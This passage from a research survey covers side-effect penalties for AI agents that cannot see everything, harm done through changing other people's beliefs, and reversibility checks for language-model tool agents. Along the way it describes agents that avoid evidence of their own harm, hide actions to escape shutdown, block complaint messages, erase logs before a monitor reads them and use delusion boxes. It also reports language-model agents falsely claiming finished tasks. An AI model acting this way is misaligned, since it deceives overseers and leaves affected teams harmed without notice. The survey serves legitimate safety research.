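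Some harm also depends on a whole sequence of actions. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues) gives the example of a car that splashes people. Users may tolerate this once but not often, and the car's state description may not include how often it has happened. The method learns from complete journeys labelled by severity. It trains a finite state controller, a small memory that updates after each step, to predict the label. The agent then plans with limits on the expected frequency of each kind of harm and on the loss of task reward. In tests in two domains, the method learned from limited data and did better than the earlier approach of Saisubramanian and colleagues.

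This kind of memory could help with hidden facts that leave traces in what the agent has observed, such as a mark in a log it read earlier, but not when harmful and harmless histories look the same to the agent. For such cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues propose having a person change the environment. The agent shows the person examples of how it plans to act, and the person can then remove the rug from its path. The agent does not need to know about the rug, but the person has to recognise the danger.

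### Limiting the set of variables

Designers can also restrict the assumption to a list of outside variables they consider important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more gradual version for relative reachability, in which each state is weighted by how much people value being able to reach it. Designers could learn these weights from human feedback. The inaccessible shell could then have zero weight and the other team's job a large one.

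Leaving a variable off the list, like making the two-sided assumption, stops the penalty from responding to any change in that variable. A shorter list therefore makes the agent more useful but leaves more harm unpenalized. DomPolicies avoids this trade-off in its own setting because it drops a feature only when no best policy would change it, whatever the user's answer. This works only because the agent knows which features each policy changes.

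A simple cut-off for small risks can remove risks that matter when added together. Suppose the designers drop every team whose expected harm is below 0.01. If there are 100 teams with an expected harm of 0.001 each, they would drop all 100, and the penalty would fall from 0.1 to zero. Applying the cut-off to the teams as a group would keep the penalty at 0.1. The designers wouldn't need to identify the teams, but they would need a rough estimate of how many there are and how often actions of this kind cause harm.

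## Does a penalty over beliefs reward the agent for not looking?

An agent has a reason to avoid evidence if its penalty ignores small probabilities of harm, but not if the penalty is linear in the agent's own belief. Timing also matters, because evidence can change what the agent does if it arrives before an action, but may change only the size of the penalty if it arrives afterwards.

### Looking before an action

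In the latest version of the folder example, deletion earns 1, archiving earns 0.6 and $\beta$ is 5. When the probability of dependence is 0.1, reading the full log before choosing raises the agent's expected net value from 0.55 to 0.91, if reading takes no time and itself subtracts nothing from that value.

Weaker evidence is worth less. If the agent can only check the access log for a mark, the average is 0.83.

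The agent looks only because of the penalty. Deleting the folder earns the same task reward whether or not anybody needs it, so without a penalty the agent would have no reason to read either log.

*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) proves a general version of this result for multi-step plans. An agent that plans to respond to what it will observe never expects to do worse than one that plans as if it would learn nothing more. The proof assumes that the reward for each belief is an average over hidden states, as it is under version A of the penalty.

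### Looking after an action

Suppose the agent has already deleted the folder and can now read the log to find out whether it broke the job. It expects its belief to stay the same on average:

$$\sum_o \Pr(o\,|\,b)\,b_o(s)=b(s)$$

Here $b_o$ is the belief after observation $o$. If the agent expected looking to raise its estimate of the harm, it should have raised the estimate already. A penalty that is linear in the belief therefore has the same average whether or not the agent looks. That average is 0.1 in this case, because the log shows a broken job one time in ten.

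When the agent looks, a convex penalty, one whose graph curves upwards, can only rise on average or stay the same. Suppose the designers want the agent to ignore small risks, so they penalise only the part of the expected harm above 0.2. If the agent doesn't look, the expected harm is 0.1 and the penalty is 0. If it looks, it has a 0.1 chance of finding a broken job and getting a penalty of 0.8, so the average penalty is 0.08. With $\beta=5$, the agent expects to lose 0.4 by looking.

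Concave penalties have the opposite effect. They include conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes, and the worst-case penalty.

| Penalty after deleting the folder | Without looking | Average after reading the full log |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss (linear) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only expected harm above 0.2 (convex) | 0 | 0.08 |
| CVaR with $\alpha=0.25$ (concave) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
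| Worst case (concave) | 1 | 0.1 |

An agent with the worst-case penalty would give up as much as 4.5 in reward to learn whether it had done any harm, even if it could no longer repair anything. This is a problem when its checking bothers people. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that an agent with a reason to learn what its user wants might forcefully interrogate the user.

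### When a penalty discourages looking first

A convex penalty can also make the agent avoid evidence before it acts. With the threshold of 0.2, deleting the folder without reading the log scores 1. If the agent reads the log first and finds that the job depends on the folder, it archives the folder instead and scores 0.6, because the harm from archiving is below the threshold. Reading first therefore scores $0.9\times1+0.1\times0.6=0.96$ on average. The agent scores higher by not looking, even though it then breaks the job one time in ten. It reads the log only if the initial probability of dependence is above about 0.217.

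A penalty can create this incentive even without a threshold. Version B averages the attainable values over the belief before it takes the absolute difference, which makes the penalty convex in the belief. Learning more can therefore raise an action's expected penalty but cannot lower it. In the file-conversion example, the conversion has an even chance of helping or harming another team's job, and version B's penalty is 0. If the agent first finds out which format the job reads, the penalty becomes 0.5 whatever the answer. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the conversion earns 0.3. An agent that doesn't know the format converts the file. An agent that knows it does nothing, even if the conversion would have helped, so it expects to lose 0.3 by finding out. If the penalty counts only decreases in attainable value, that expected loss falls to 0.15.

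Turner's penalty in *Towards a New Impact Measure* averages in the same order, so it can have the same fault. The post proves that, if the unit of impact stays fixed, the agent's average evaluation of a given plan does not change over time, because the agent never expects to update its model in a particular direction. But that theorem compares the same plan at two times, so it does not show that looking and then converting the file gets the same penalty as converting it without looking.

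Worst-case rules can also discourage looking if the agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single belief. *When Ignorance is Bliss* describes an agent that knows how likely an event is but not how an observation relates to it. If the agent updates every distribution in its set, it knows nothing about the event's probability afterwards, whatever it observes, which statisticians call dilation.

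Suppose the designers know that one folder in ten supports somebody's job but have no idea what a mark in the access log means. Before the agent reads the log, archiving the folder is worth 0.55. Once it has read the log, the probability that somebody's job depends on the folder could be anything from 0 to 1, and the worst-case value of archiving falls to 0.1. The agent would therefore give up as much as 0.45 to avoid seeing the log. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) shows that ignoring an observation is sometimes the best worst-case rule. An agent that followed such a rule would have no reason to avoid the log, but would also learn nothing from it.

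### Manipulating the evidence

Turner's 2018 post lists several ways besides looking away that an agent could get around the post's own penalty. In one, called observational wireheading, the agent builds a device that detects which goal it is pursuing and shows it observations that this goal scores highly. Every auxiliary goal then seems as attainable as before, while the agent pursues its real task without restraint. In another, called concealment, the agent hides an action so that people do not react to it. If people would switch the agent off if they discovered the action, taking it openly would reduce the agent's ability to achieve almost any goal. Hiding the action avoids that part of the penalty.

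If the auxiliary goal is to get through the week without a complaint, the agent can avoid the penalty with a much simpler trick, which is to block incoming messages before deleting the folder. In that version of the folder example, where 60% of broken jobs lead to a complaint, deletion alone has a penalty of 0.3. Blocking messages has no penalty, because no complaint would have come if the agent had then done nothing. Deleting the folder afterwards has no penalty either, because no complaint can arrive.

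Earlier work studied the same behaviour in agents that maximise reward. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any others it chooses. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises their argument, a reward-seeking agent would use the box because it could then get the maximum reward of 1 at every step, which is more than it would average otherwise. An agent rewarded for predicting its observations would also use it, because the box is easier to predict than the world. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns little from observations it programmed itself. These arguments concern an agent's main objective, not impact penalties.

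### Intent verification

Turner's proposed remedy is intent verification, which blocks any action that does not help with the task. The agent may take action $a$ only if

$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h_{<t}a)>Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h_{<t}\varnothing)$$

where $u_A$ is the task utility without any penalty, and $Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}$ is the most of it that the agent could expect by the end of a long fixed period. Any other action except doing nothing gets the same prohibitive penalty of 1.01 that protects the unit of impact. Blocking messages does not free any disk space, so the agent cannot do it. Turner argued that if actions are small enough, every trick on the list includes at least one step that fails this test.

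A larger action, such as "go to the store and buy food", could pass the test and still contain a trick. For these actions, Turner suggested letting the agent choose only between doing nothing and doing what an unrestricted maximiser of the task would do, and having it stop once the impact grew too large.

Some readers of the post objected that the test would block too much. Suppose making a paperclip takes five steps. After the first step, an unrestricted maximiser might drop the paperclip and start acquiring resources, so the first step would not have helped and the test would forbid it. The test could also force the agent to wait. If disk space counts only at the end of the week, deleting the folder on Monday is no better than deleting it on Tuesday, so the agent could not act until the last possible moment. Turner agreed that this could happen in predictable worlds but expected such cases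 to be rare.

Others argued that the test would allow too much, since the agent could make a harmful device pass by adding some small benefit for the task. They also doubted that it could distinguish tricks from ordinary care, because a careful plan contains steps that an unrestricted maximiser would skip. Turner replied that the test compares an action with doing nothing, so the action can pass without being the best one available. In the version for larger actions, the best unrestricted plan might begin with something dangerous, and then no part of it would be safe to follow.

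Under this definition, intent verification would also forbid reading the log, because reading it doesn't help to free disk space. The discussion does not seem to have covered this consequence. The rule would stop the agent from hiding evidence of harm, but also from checking for harm before it acts. Designers could exempt a list of approved checks, but they would have to know in advance which ones were harmless. Turner described the idea that intent verification can eliminate such tricks as speculation, and the post's gridworld experiments do not test it.

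### Fixing the penalty when the agent acts

Designers can instead calculate the penalty from the agent's belief when it acts, and not recalculate it afterwards. Looking later then has no effect on the penalty, even a convex one. But the agent can still choose how much to learn before it acts. With the threshold of 0.2, deleting the folder without looking is still worth 1, compared with 0.96 for looking first. A fixed penalty also gives the agent no reason to repair harm that it discovers later.

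A bonus for information could offset the remaining incentive. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) analyses an agent that can make an observation before committing to one of two choices. The agent receives a bonus of $w$ times the expected reduction in its uncertainty, and it observes first whenever $w$ is above a threshold. If mistakes are bad enough, it observes first even without a bonus.

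In the folder example, the full log removes about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so a bonus above 0.085 per bit would make up for the 0.04 that the agent loses by looking first. If the penalty could still change after the deletion, getting the agent to check afterwards would take a bonus ten times as large. But the bonus is the same for a bit of information about anything in the hidden state, however irrelevant. Wei also warns that an agent may neglect its task if information is weighted too heavily. A linear penalty makes the bonus unnecessary.

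### Using a separate model

The penalty could also come from a separate monitor with its own evidence. Suppose the monitor reads the full log whenever the agent acts on a folder, and still applies the threshold of 0.2. Deleting the folder without looking then has an average penalty of 0.08, whatever the agent knows, and is worth 0.6. Reading the log first is worth 0.96 because the agent can avoid the cases in which the monitor would find harm, so the convex penalty no longer discourages looking.

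However, the agent may now have a reason to destroy the monitor's evidence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent that shares its observations with its reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it also needs them. That reason disappears when the observations are separate.

Even a linear penalty has this problem. Suppose the agent reads the log first and learns that the job depends on the folder. If the monitor also reads the log, the agent's best option is archiving, which is worth 0.1. If the agent erases the log before the monitor sees it, the monitor still assigns dependence a probability of 0.1, so archiving is worth 0.55 and deletion is worth 0.5 instead of −4. The agent expects its own belief to stay the same on average, but it can predict how the monitor's belief will change. The monitor therefore needs evidence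 that the agent cannot alter, or a model that treats a missing log as a warning.

### Scoring predicted hidden states

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard developed another answer to the delusion box, calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the idea with a gridworld in which an agent should gather diamonds in a goal area but can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. If the reward depends on how many real diamonds the agent believes are in the goal area, the pictures don't increase the reward, because the agent knows that it put them on the lens.

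If a side-effect penalty depends on the agent's beliefs, those beliefs have to account for any manipulation of its observations. Suppose the agent has deleted the folder and assigns a probability of 0.1 to having broken the job. If messages can reach the agent and no complaint arrives, the probability falls to $0.04/0.94$, or about 0.043. If the agent has blocked all messages, the lack of a complaint is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 0.1. A model that did not represent the blocking would still reduce it to 0.043, so the agent could lower its penalty by blocking messages.

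The agent might also tamper with the model. The reward-tampering paper shows that an agent has no reason to do this if it evaluates all future situations with its current model and assumes that its later actions will also follow from that model. The proof assumes that the reward function stays fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly, and observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is complete. For side effects, the corresponding condition is that observations sometimes reveal the damage, and a job that breaks without leaving any trace fails it. The paper deals with tampering to gain task reward and leaves side effects to future work.

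Designers also need access to the belief the agent actually uses, which may differ from what the agent reports. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers interacted with language-model agents. Several times, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system's state showed otherwise. The trial did not involve impact penalties, but a penalty based on such reports would have missed any harm the agents failed to mention.

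## What if the beliefs that matter are other people's?

An agent can harm people by changing what they believe, even if it could undo everything it did and has lost no information itself. Penalties on the agent's own abilities mostly miss this harm. One published method accounts for it by rewarding the agent for how well other people can pursue their goals afterwards, but its designers tested it only on a robot that sees everything.

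*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic effect as a change to what a person or another agent knows or believes. It is a side effect if the agent's objective did not specify it. Ordinary reward functions depend only on the state of the environment, so they specify nothing about beliefs. Knowledge has to be true, so an agent can destroy knowledge without changing any belief. For example, if somebody secretly eats the cake in the fridge, the cake's owner still believes it is there but no longer knows it.

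The cake is a case of false belief. An agent can also cause false beliefs by giving out wrong information or by doing something that onlookers misread. It can cause ignorance by changing somebody's password or moving objects to unknown places. A robot that clears a table by throwing things over its shoulder can also make itself ignorant of where they are. True beliefs can be harmful too. Suppose Bob believes that the mall is closed but would be safe if it were open. In fact, it is open and there is a pandemic. If his virtual assistant tells him the mall is open, he may go there and get infected.

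In a talk about this work, also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones. People can see physical damage and respond to it, but they cannot inspect another person's beliefs.

### Why the state alone does not determine the value

The method extends *Be Considerate*, earlier work by the same group. As in that work, the robot finishes its task before anyone else acts, and it sees the whole world, so it faces an MDP. The human who acts afterwards sees only part of the same world and so faces a POMDP. When the robot finishes, it receives extra reward in proportion to the human's expected return (total reward).

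*Be Considerate* calculated this return from the final state, which does not work when the human has only a partial view. Suppose the robot has moved some dishes to another cupboard. A person who saw this will go straight to the right cupboard, while one who did not will search the old one first. The returns differ even though the kitchen is in the same state in both cases.

Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, prove that the value of a state is generally ill-defined for such a person. To calculate it, one needs the probability of each action in state $s$:

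$$\Pr(a\,|\,s)=\sum_h \Pr(h\,|\,s)\,\pi(a;h)$$

Here $\pi(a;h)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ after history $h$. The sum covers histories of every length because the state does not determine how much time has passed. But histories keep getting longer and never settle into a fixed distribution, so $\Pr(h\,|\,s)$ is not well defined. The attainable values in the standard AUP penalty avoid this problem because they are defined for an agent that sees the state and needs no history.

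Fixing the time would make the value well-defined, but it would still average over people who have seen different things. Baisero and Amato use a value function of both history and state instead:

$$V^\pi(h,s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\,\Big|\,h,s\right]$$

where $r_k$ is the reward $k$ steps later. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines how the world will respond. Averaging $V^\pi(h,s)$ over the states that are possible given $h$ yields the correct value of the history. In their tests on eight navigation tasks, agents trained with state-only values kept up with the best method on just one. In two of the tasks, the agent has to choose between two exits and can first visit a "priest" to find out which is the good one. Only agents trained with history-state values learned to solve them.

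The robot's reward at each step is then

$$r'=\begin{cases}\alpha_1 r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{before the end}\\[2pt] \alpha_1 r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V\sim P}\left[V(h,s_{t+1})\right] & \text{at the final step}\end{cases}$$

where $r$ is its task reward, $h$ is what the human has observed of the robot's actions, and $P$ is the robot's probability distribution over the human's possible value functions. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set how much the robot's own task and the human's prospects count.

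This formula also rewards the robot for making the human better off. To penalise only harm, Klassen and colleagues suggest capping the expected value at what the human could have expected in the initial state. The cap applies to the average, so gains can offset losses, as they do in version B of the AUP penalty. *Be Considerate* avoided this by applying the cap to each value function separately.

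### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the method in a small simulated kitchen. The robot cooks a meal and leaves before the human comes in. The human has not seen what the robot did and cannot see into closed cupboards. Almost every action reduces the reward of whoever takes it by 1. They compared their robot with one that had only its task reward and one that considered the human but assumed the human could see everything. The table shows the extra reward or loss for the human.

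| Experiment | Their method | Task reward only | Assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: human needs the dishes | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B: human needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C: as A, but human checks one cupboard | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D: wet-floor sign | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| E: expired food | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In the first three experiments, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and does not know which the human will want. With only its task reward, it leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the human sees everything uses the right-hand cupboard, which is easier for the human to reach. With the new method, the robot takes 4 extra steps to put everything back where the human expects it. In experiment C, the loss is infinite if the dishes have moved, because the human gives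 up after checking one cupboard and cannot finish the task.

In experiment D, the human cannot see that the floor is wet but can see a warning sign. The shortest path for the robot would knock the sign over, and the human would then slip. The robot using the new method takes a detour that lowers its reward by 2. Assuming that the human sees everything doesn't help here, because such a human would not need the sign.

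Experiment E is a case of a harmful true belief. If the robot leaves a cupboard open, the human sees food inside but not that it has expired. The human then loses 3 in time and 5 from getting sick. The robot using the new method closes the cupboard.

Klassen and colleagues did not include relative reachability or AUP in the comparison. Undiscounted relative reachability would probably not penalize the moved dishes or the open cupboard, since the robot could reverse both. An AUP goal about learning whether the floor is wet would not penalize the fallen sign either, because the robot already knows.

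The experiments show that the method can work as intended, but they are a weak test of how well it would work elsewhere. The outcome of every action is certain, the robot sees everything, and the designers wrote the possible human policies by hand. They also reported only one setting of the weights, with $\alpha_1=1$ and $\alpha_2=4.01$. With equal weights, the robot would not have put the dishes back, because leaving everything in the corner saves it 4 steps and adds 3.5 steps on average for the human, half of the 7 in experiment A.

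An earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggests how a robot could avoid needing the hand-written policies. The robot would sample reward functions the human might have, learn a good policy for each, and estimate the resulting values. It would need to know what the human can observe. A policy learned this way may also be too competent. It would probably check the second cupboard, which the human in experiment C doesn't do.

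### Stable, true and useful beliefs

The robot in experiment E protects the human by hiding something, and it cannot warn the human that the food has expired. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals must sometimes hide information. In one example, an assistant knows which versions of a program will work on a person's computer but cannot tell the person, so its best option is to remove the other versions from the list the person sees. If the assistant can send messages freely, there is always an equally good solution that hides nothing. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

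The kitchen robot would not prefer honesty just because it could send a message. If a warning and a closed door both prevent the illness and reduce the robot's own reward by the same amount, the method ranks them equally, because the human's reward does not depend on knowing about the food. The workshop paper mentions a related danger, a news app that censors bad news to avoid upsetting its readers.

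The method never represents the human's beliefs explicitly, and they affect the reward only through the value functions. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that the method therefore cannot directly penalise false beliefs and has difficulty with goals such as finding out where something is. An alternative is to penalise any change in what people believe, but they object that stable beliefs may be undesirable when the world is changing. They mention a 2020 paper by Wang and others that included a reward for keeping a human's belief stable, though not for safety purposes.

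The folder example shows how badly this could go. Suppose another team is certain that a folder is in its usual place, and the agent archives it. If the agent tells the team, restoring the folder takes an hour. Otherwise the team spends five hours finding and restoring it. A different penalty would measure how much less probability the team gives to the truth:

$$\max\left(b_H^{\varnothing}(s^{\varnothing})-b_H^{a}(s^{a}),\,0\right)$$

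Here $s^a$ is the true state after action $a$, and $b_H^a$ is the team's belief at that point. The symbol $\varnothing$ marks the same quantities after doing nothing. This formula is an illustration, not a published proposal.

| Action | Change in the team's belief | Loss of true belief | Hours the team loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archive the folder, tell the team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
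| Archive the folder, tell nobody | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Archive a folder the team never uses, tell nobody | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A penalty on changed beliefs rewards the agent for keeping quiet. The penalty on lost true beliefs corrects that, but it is as large for a mistake about an unused folder as for one that wastes five hours. It also wouldn't apply to the exposed food, since the human's new belief that there is food in the cupboard is true. Counting the hours lost handles all of these cases, provided the agent knows what the team is trying to do.

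Planning methods for rewards of this kind already exist. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability*, Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025) let designers define an agent's reward directly on an observer's belief. One of their rewards penalises the distance between the observer's belief and the agent's true goal, so the agent acts in ways that make its goal easy to guess. If the observer's belief were about the location of a folder instead, the same reward would penalise false beliefs about that location. The agent can plan using only the state and the observer's current belief. However, the best attainable value can jump when that belief changes slightly, so a small error in modelling the observer could have a large effect. Lepers and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state and everything the observer sees.

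### When the robot cannot see everything either

Nobody appears to have tested a penalty on people's beliefs with an agent that is itself uncertain about the world. The Toronto group's next paper on considerate agents, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024), describes ideas from *Be Considerate* and uses values that depend only on the state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) cites both papers on epistemic side effects.

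An uncertain agent would need a belief about the hidden state $s$, about what the other person has observed, $h$, and about that person's value function $V$. Combining the history-state value with version A of the AUP penalty suggests

$$P(b,a)=\sum_{s,h,V}b(s,h,V)\,\max\left(V(h^{\varnothing},s^{\varnothing})-V(h^a,s^a),\,0\right)$$

where $h^a$ and $s^a$ are the person's history and the state of the world after action $a$. As in Armstrong's construction, chance events count as part of the hidden state.

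The agent cannot estimate the three unknowns separately. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 that another team's job depends on the folder, and posts a notice before archiving it. Without the notice, the expected loss is $0.5\times5=2.5$ hours. If 60% of teams read such notices, the expected loss appears to fall to $0.5\times(0.6\times1+0.4\times5)=1.3$ hours. But teams that rely on a folder without telling anyone may also be the ones that ignore notices. If only 20% of those teams read them, the expected loss is actually 2.1 hours.

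Planning also becomes harder. Emmons and colleagues note that finding the best pair of policies for a human and an assistant who each see only part of the world is NEXP-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. An assistant that treats the human's policy as fixed has an easier problem, an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes the human's history. The number of possible histories still grows exponentially with time.

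The method in *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) avoids most of this computation by tracking a person's beliefs without computing an optimal plan. In the study, 30 people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards. The agent estimated what each teacher thought it knew and pointed out apparent mistakes, such as believing the agent had already ruled out an alternative. This led teachers to choose significantly more informative cards. The agent could improve its estimates because it saw every card a teacher placed, but it would have no such evidence about a team it never encounters.

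Language models could supply some of the missing psychology, as Klassen and colleagues suggested in 2023. *UserHarness* (2026) has a model keep a ledger of events and who observed them, with the rule that anyone who did not observe a change keeps their old belief. That rule would correctly predict that the other team still expects to find its folder, but only if someone has first entered the team in the ledger.

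People outside the conversation also lack information about the agent. Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows an assistant's policy and how the world works can form accurate probabilities about the state even if the assistant hides things. Somebody who knew that the kitchen robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard would look there first. A team that has never heard of the agent cannot make this correction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the items it examined. Those people rarely received notice or had a way to challenge the action, and they may discover what an agent did only when something stops working.

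## Can these penalties be applied to language-model agents that act through software tools?

Developers could apply these penalties to language-model agents one tool call at a time, but there appears to be no published implementation of relative reachability or AUP in its original form for such agents. These agents use a language model to choose which software tools to call, such as a command line, a database or a mail service. Researchers have rated how reversible many tool calls are, and have built systems that undo some of them. This work mostly leaves out the agent's beliefs about people and programs that a call may affect out of its sight.

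### What the agent sees, and what could replace the formulas' inputs

The agent observes command output, file contents, replies from services and sometimes screenshots. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) models tool-use tasks as POMDPs whose hidden state is, for example, a database or a workspace. Even on the agent's own machine, a command line does not show background processes, file locks or system service settings unless the agent asks for them, as *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) notes. The agent also misses things further away, such as the jobs that will read a file tomorrow, the recipients of a message and the other users of an account. Information also goes out of date. *EnvOS* (2026) tests agents on this by changing the location of a clinic session, or the limit of an insurance policy, after the agent has read it.

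The agent's belief could be a list of possible hidden facts, with a probability for each. The language model could write the list itself, or a separate program could maintain it, as in *Belief-State Engine* (2026). The baseline would be the situation if the agent did not make the tool call. The auxiliary goals would be conditions that designers can test, such as "every scheduled job can run" or "last week's data can be restored".

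AUP also needs the value attainable for each goal after the tool call, which is hard to calculate for a whole computer network. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates a related quantity, empowerment, which measures how much an agent's choices can influence what happens next. The paper uses the estimate to evaluate agents, not to penalise their actions.

### A penalty built from reviewers' scores

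Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, come closest to an implementation. They keep the shape of the AUP penalty but replace the attainable utilities with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller language models:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

Here $q_i(s,a)$ is the score that overseer $i$ gives to action $a$, and $a_0$ is a cautious baseline action. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of $U(s,a)-\lambda_t\Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own score for the action. The weight $\lambda_t$ plays the part of $\beta$, and it changes after every action:

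$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm that the designers will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. Harm raises the weight and harmless actions lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm ends up no higher than $\alpha$, provided that the baseline action is harmless and every other action differs from it in at least one overseer's score.

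In a test on real software problems, weaker models that reviewed a stronger agent's code kept its rate of harmful changes close to the chosen targets. The other main test used text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. In one game, the violation rate was 21.5% without a penalty and 10.9% with a target of 10%. The average reward fell from 54 to 49, while an agent that always took the safest action averaged 35.

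An overseer's score is a judgment based only on what the overseer can see. If no overseer knows that another team's job needs a folder, they may score deleting it the same as leaving it alone, and no value of $\lambda_t$ will discourage deletion. Unreported harm also biases the adjustment rule, as it does a penalty learned from feedback. If people report only 60% of the harm and $\alpha$ is 0.05, the rule keeps the reported rate at 0.05, but the true rate may be as high as 0.083.

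In the game experiments, $\lambda_t$ started at zero, so the penalty had no effect until the first violation. This is the unprotected learning period that Schimpf and Fluri criticised in earlier methods.

### Rating whether a call can be undone

Most work on tool calls rates reversibility directly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software.

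| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the previous state exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

An R1 rating requires a full record of the previous state and permission to write it back. It also requires that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it, which the agent often cannot observe. With help from an AI system, Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, agreed with 75 and rated 67 as harder to reverse than the draft had. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could undo it.

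By default, the system asks a person before any call in classes R2 to R4, and it puts tools it does not recognise in R4. This resembles treating everything unobserved as irreversible, except that the agent asks for approval instead of doing nothing. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs to see how often the system would interrupt people. With an added check for possible data leaks, it would have asked 1,904 times, about 1.6 times per run. A simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have asked 1,895 times, so the finer classes did not reduce interruptions.

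Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, give each call a score between 0 and 1. The program searches hand-written rules for a sequence of steps that would undo the call. A step that restores the previous state exactly can score up to 1, and a partial remedy scores less according to what it loses. Effects outside the system score 0. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

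$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

where $\pi$ is the sequence and $u$ is a step in it. The program blocks calls that score below 0.80.

Like the unreachability measure, the minimum stops changing with further damage once one step scores 0. The score also doesn't account for the baseline or the task reward. If the only remedy loses a quarter of the value, the score is at most 0.75 and the program blocks the call, however useful the call would be.

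Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.29 to 0.47 for one small model but fell from 0.66 to 0.54 for the strongest model. The researchers caution that task reward does not directly measure how much harm the program prevented.

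*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a system that assumes a call had no side effects if it cannot find a way to compensate for that call. A penalty built on this rule would be zero for exactly the calls the system doesn't know how to reverse.

Neither the five classes nor the POLAR score includes the probability that anyone relies on what changes. Deleting a forgotten file can receive the same rating as deleting one used to run payroll. Designers could therefore use the ratings to help supply the loss $d(s,a)$ in the expected-loss penalty, but they would still need the belief $b(s)$.

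### What undo systems restore

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between the agent's context, which a program can always restore by cutting off the later text, and the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. A penalty for failing to return to a former belief is therefore almost meaningless for a language-model agent. The agent could delete a customer's records and then, without restoring them, regain its old belief by cutting its context back to an earlier point.

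*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 offer any rollback, and that the ability to undo effects on the outside world, such as payments, is rarer still. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores the agent's context and environment together, while keeping a memory of earlier attempts so the agent does not lose what it learned.

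Restoring the environment can have side effects. In *EvoUndo* (2026), the task was to undo one change without losing a legitimate later one, and restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 tests because it erased the later change. Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring a snapshot erased the second person's work in all their tests with files that two people had edited. Merging the versions kept that work if it was in a separate paragraph. If both edits were on the same line, the merge program did not change the file. A reachability penalty that measures only whether the agent can return to the original state would treat restoring the snapshot as a complete fix.

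Reachability is also calculated for the best available policy, and real agents fall well short of it. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks and had 12 models continue from the moment after each error. They first looked for a fix to each error, finding one for 57 and proving that none existed for 15. Even with full access to the simulation, they could not determine whether the other 57 could be fixed.

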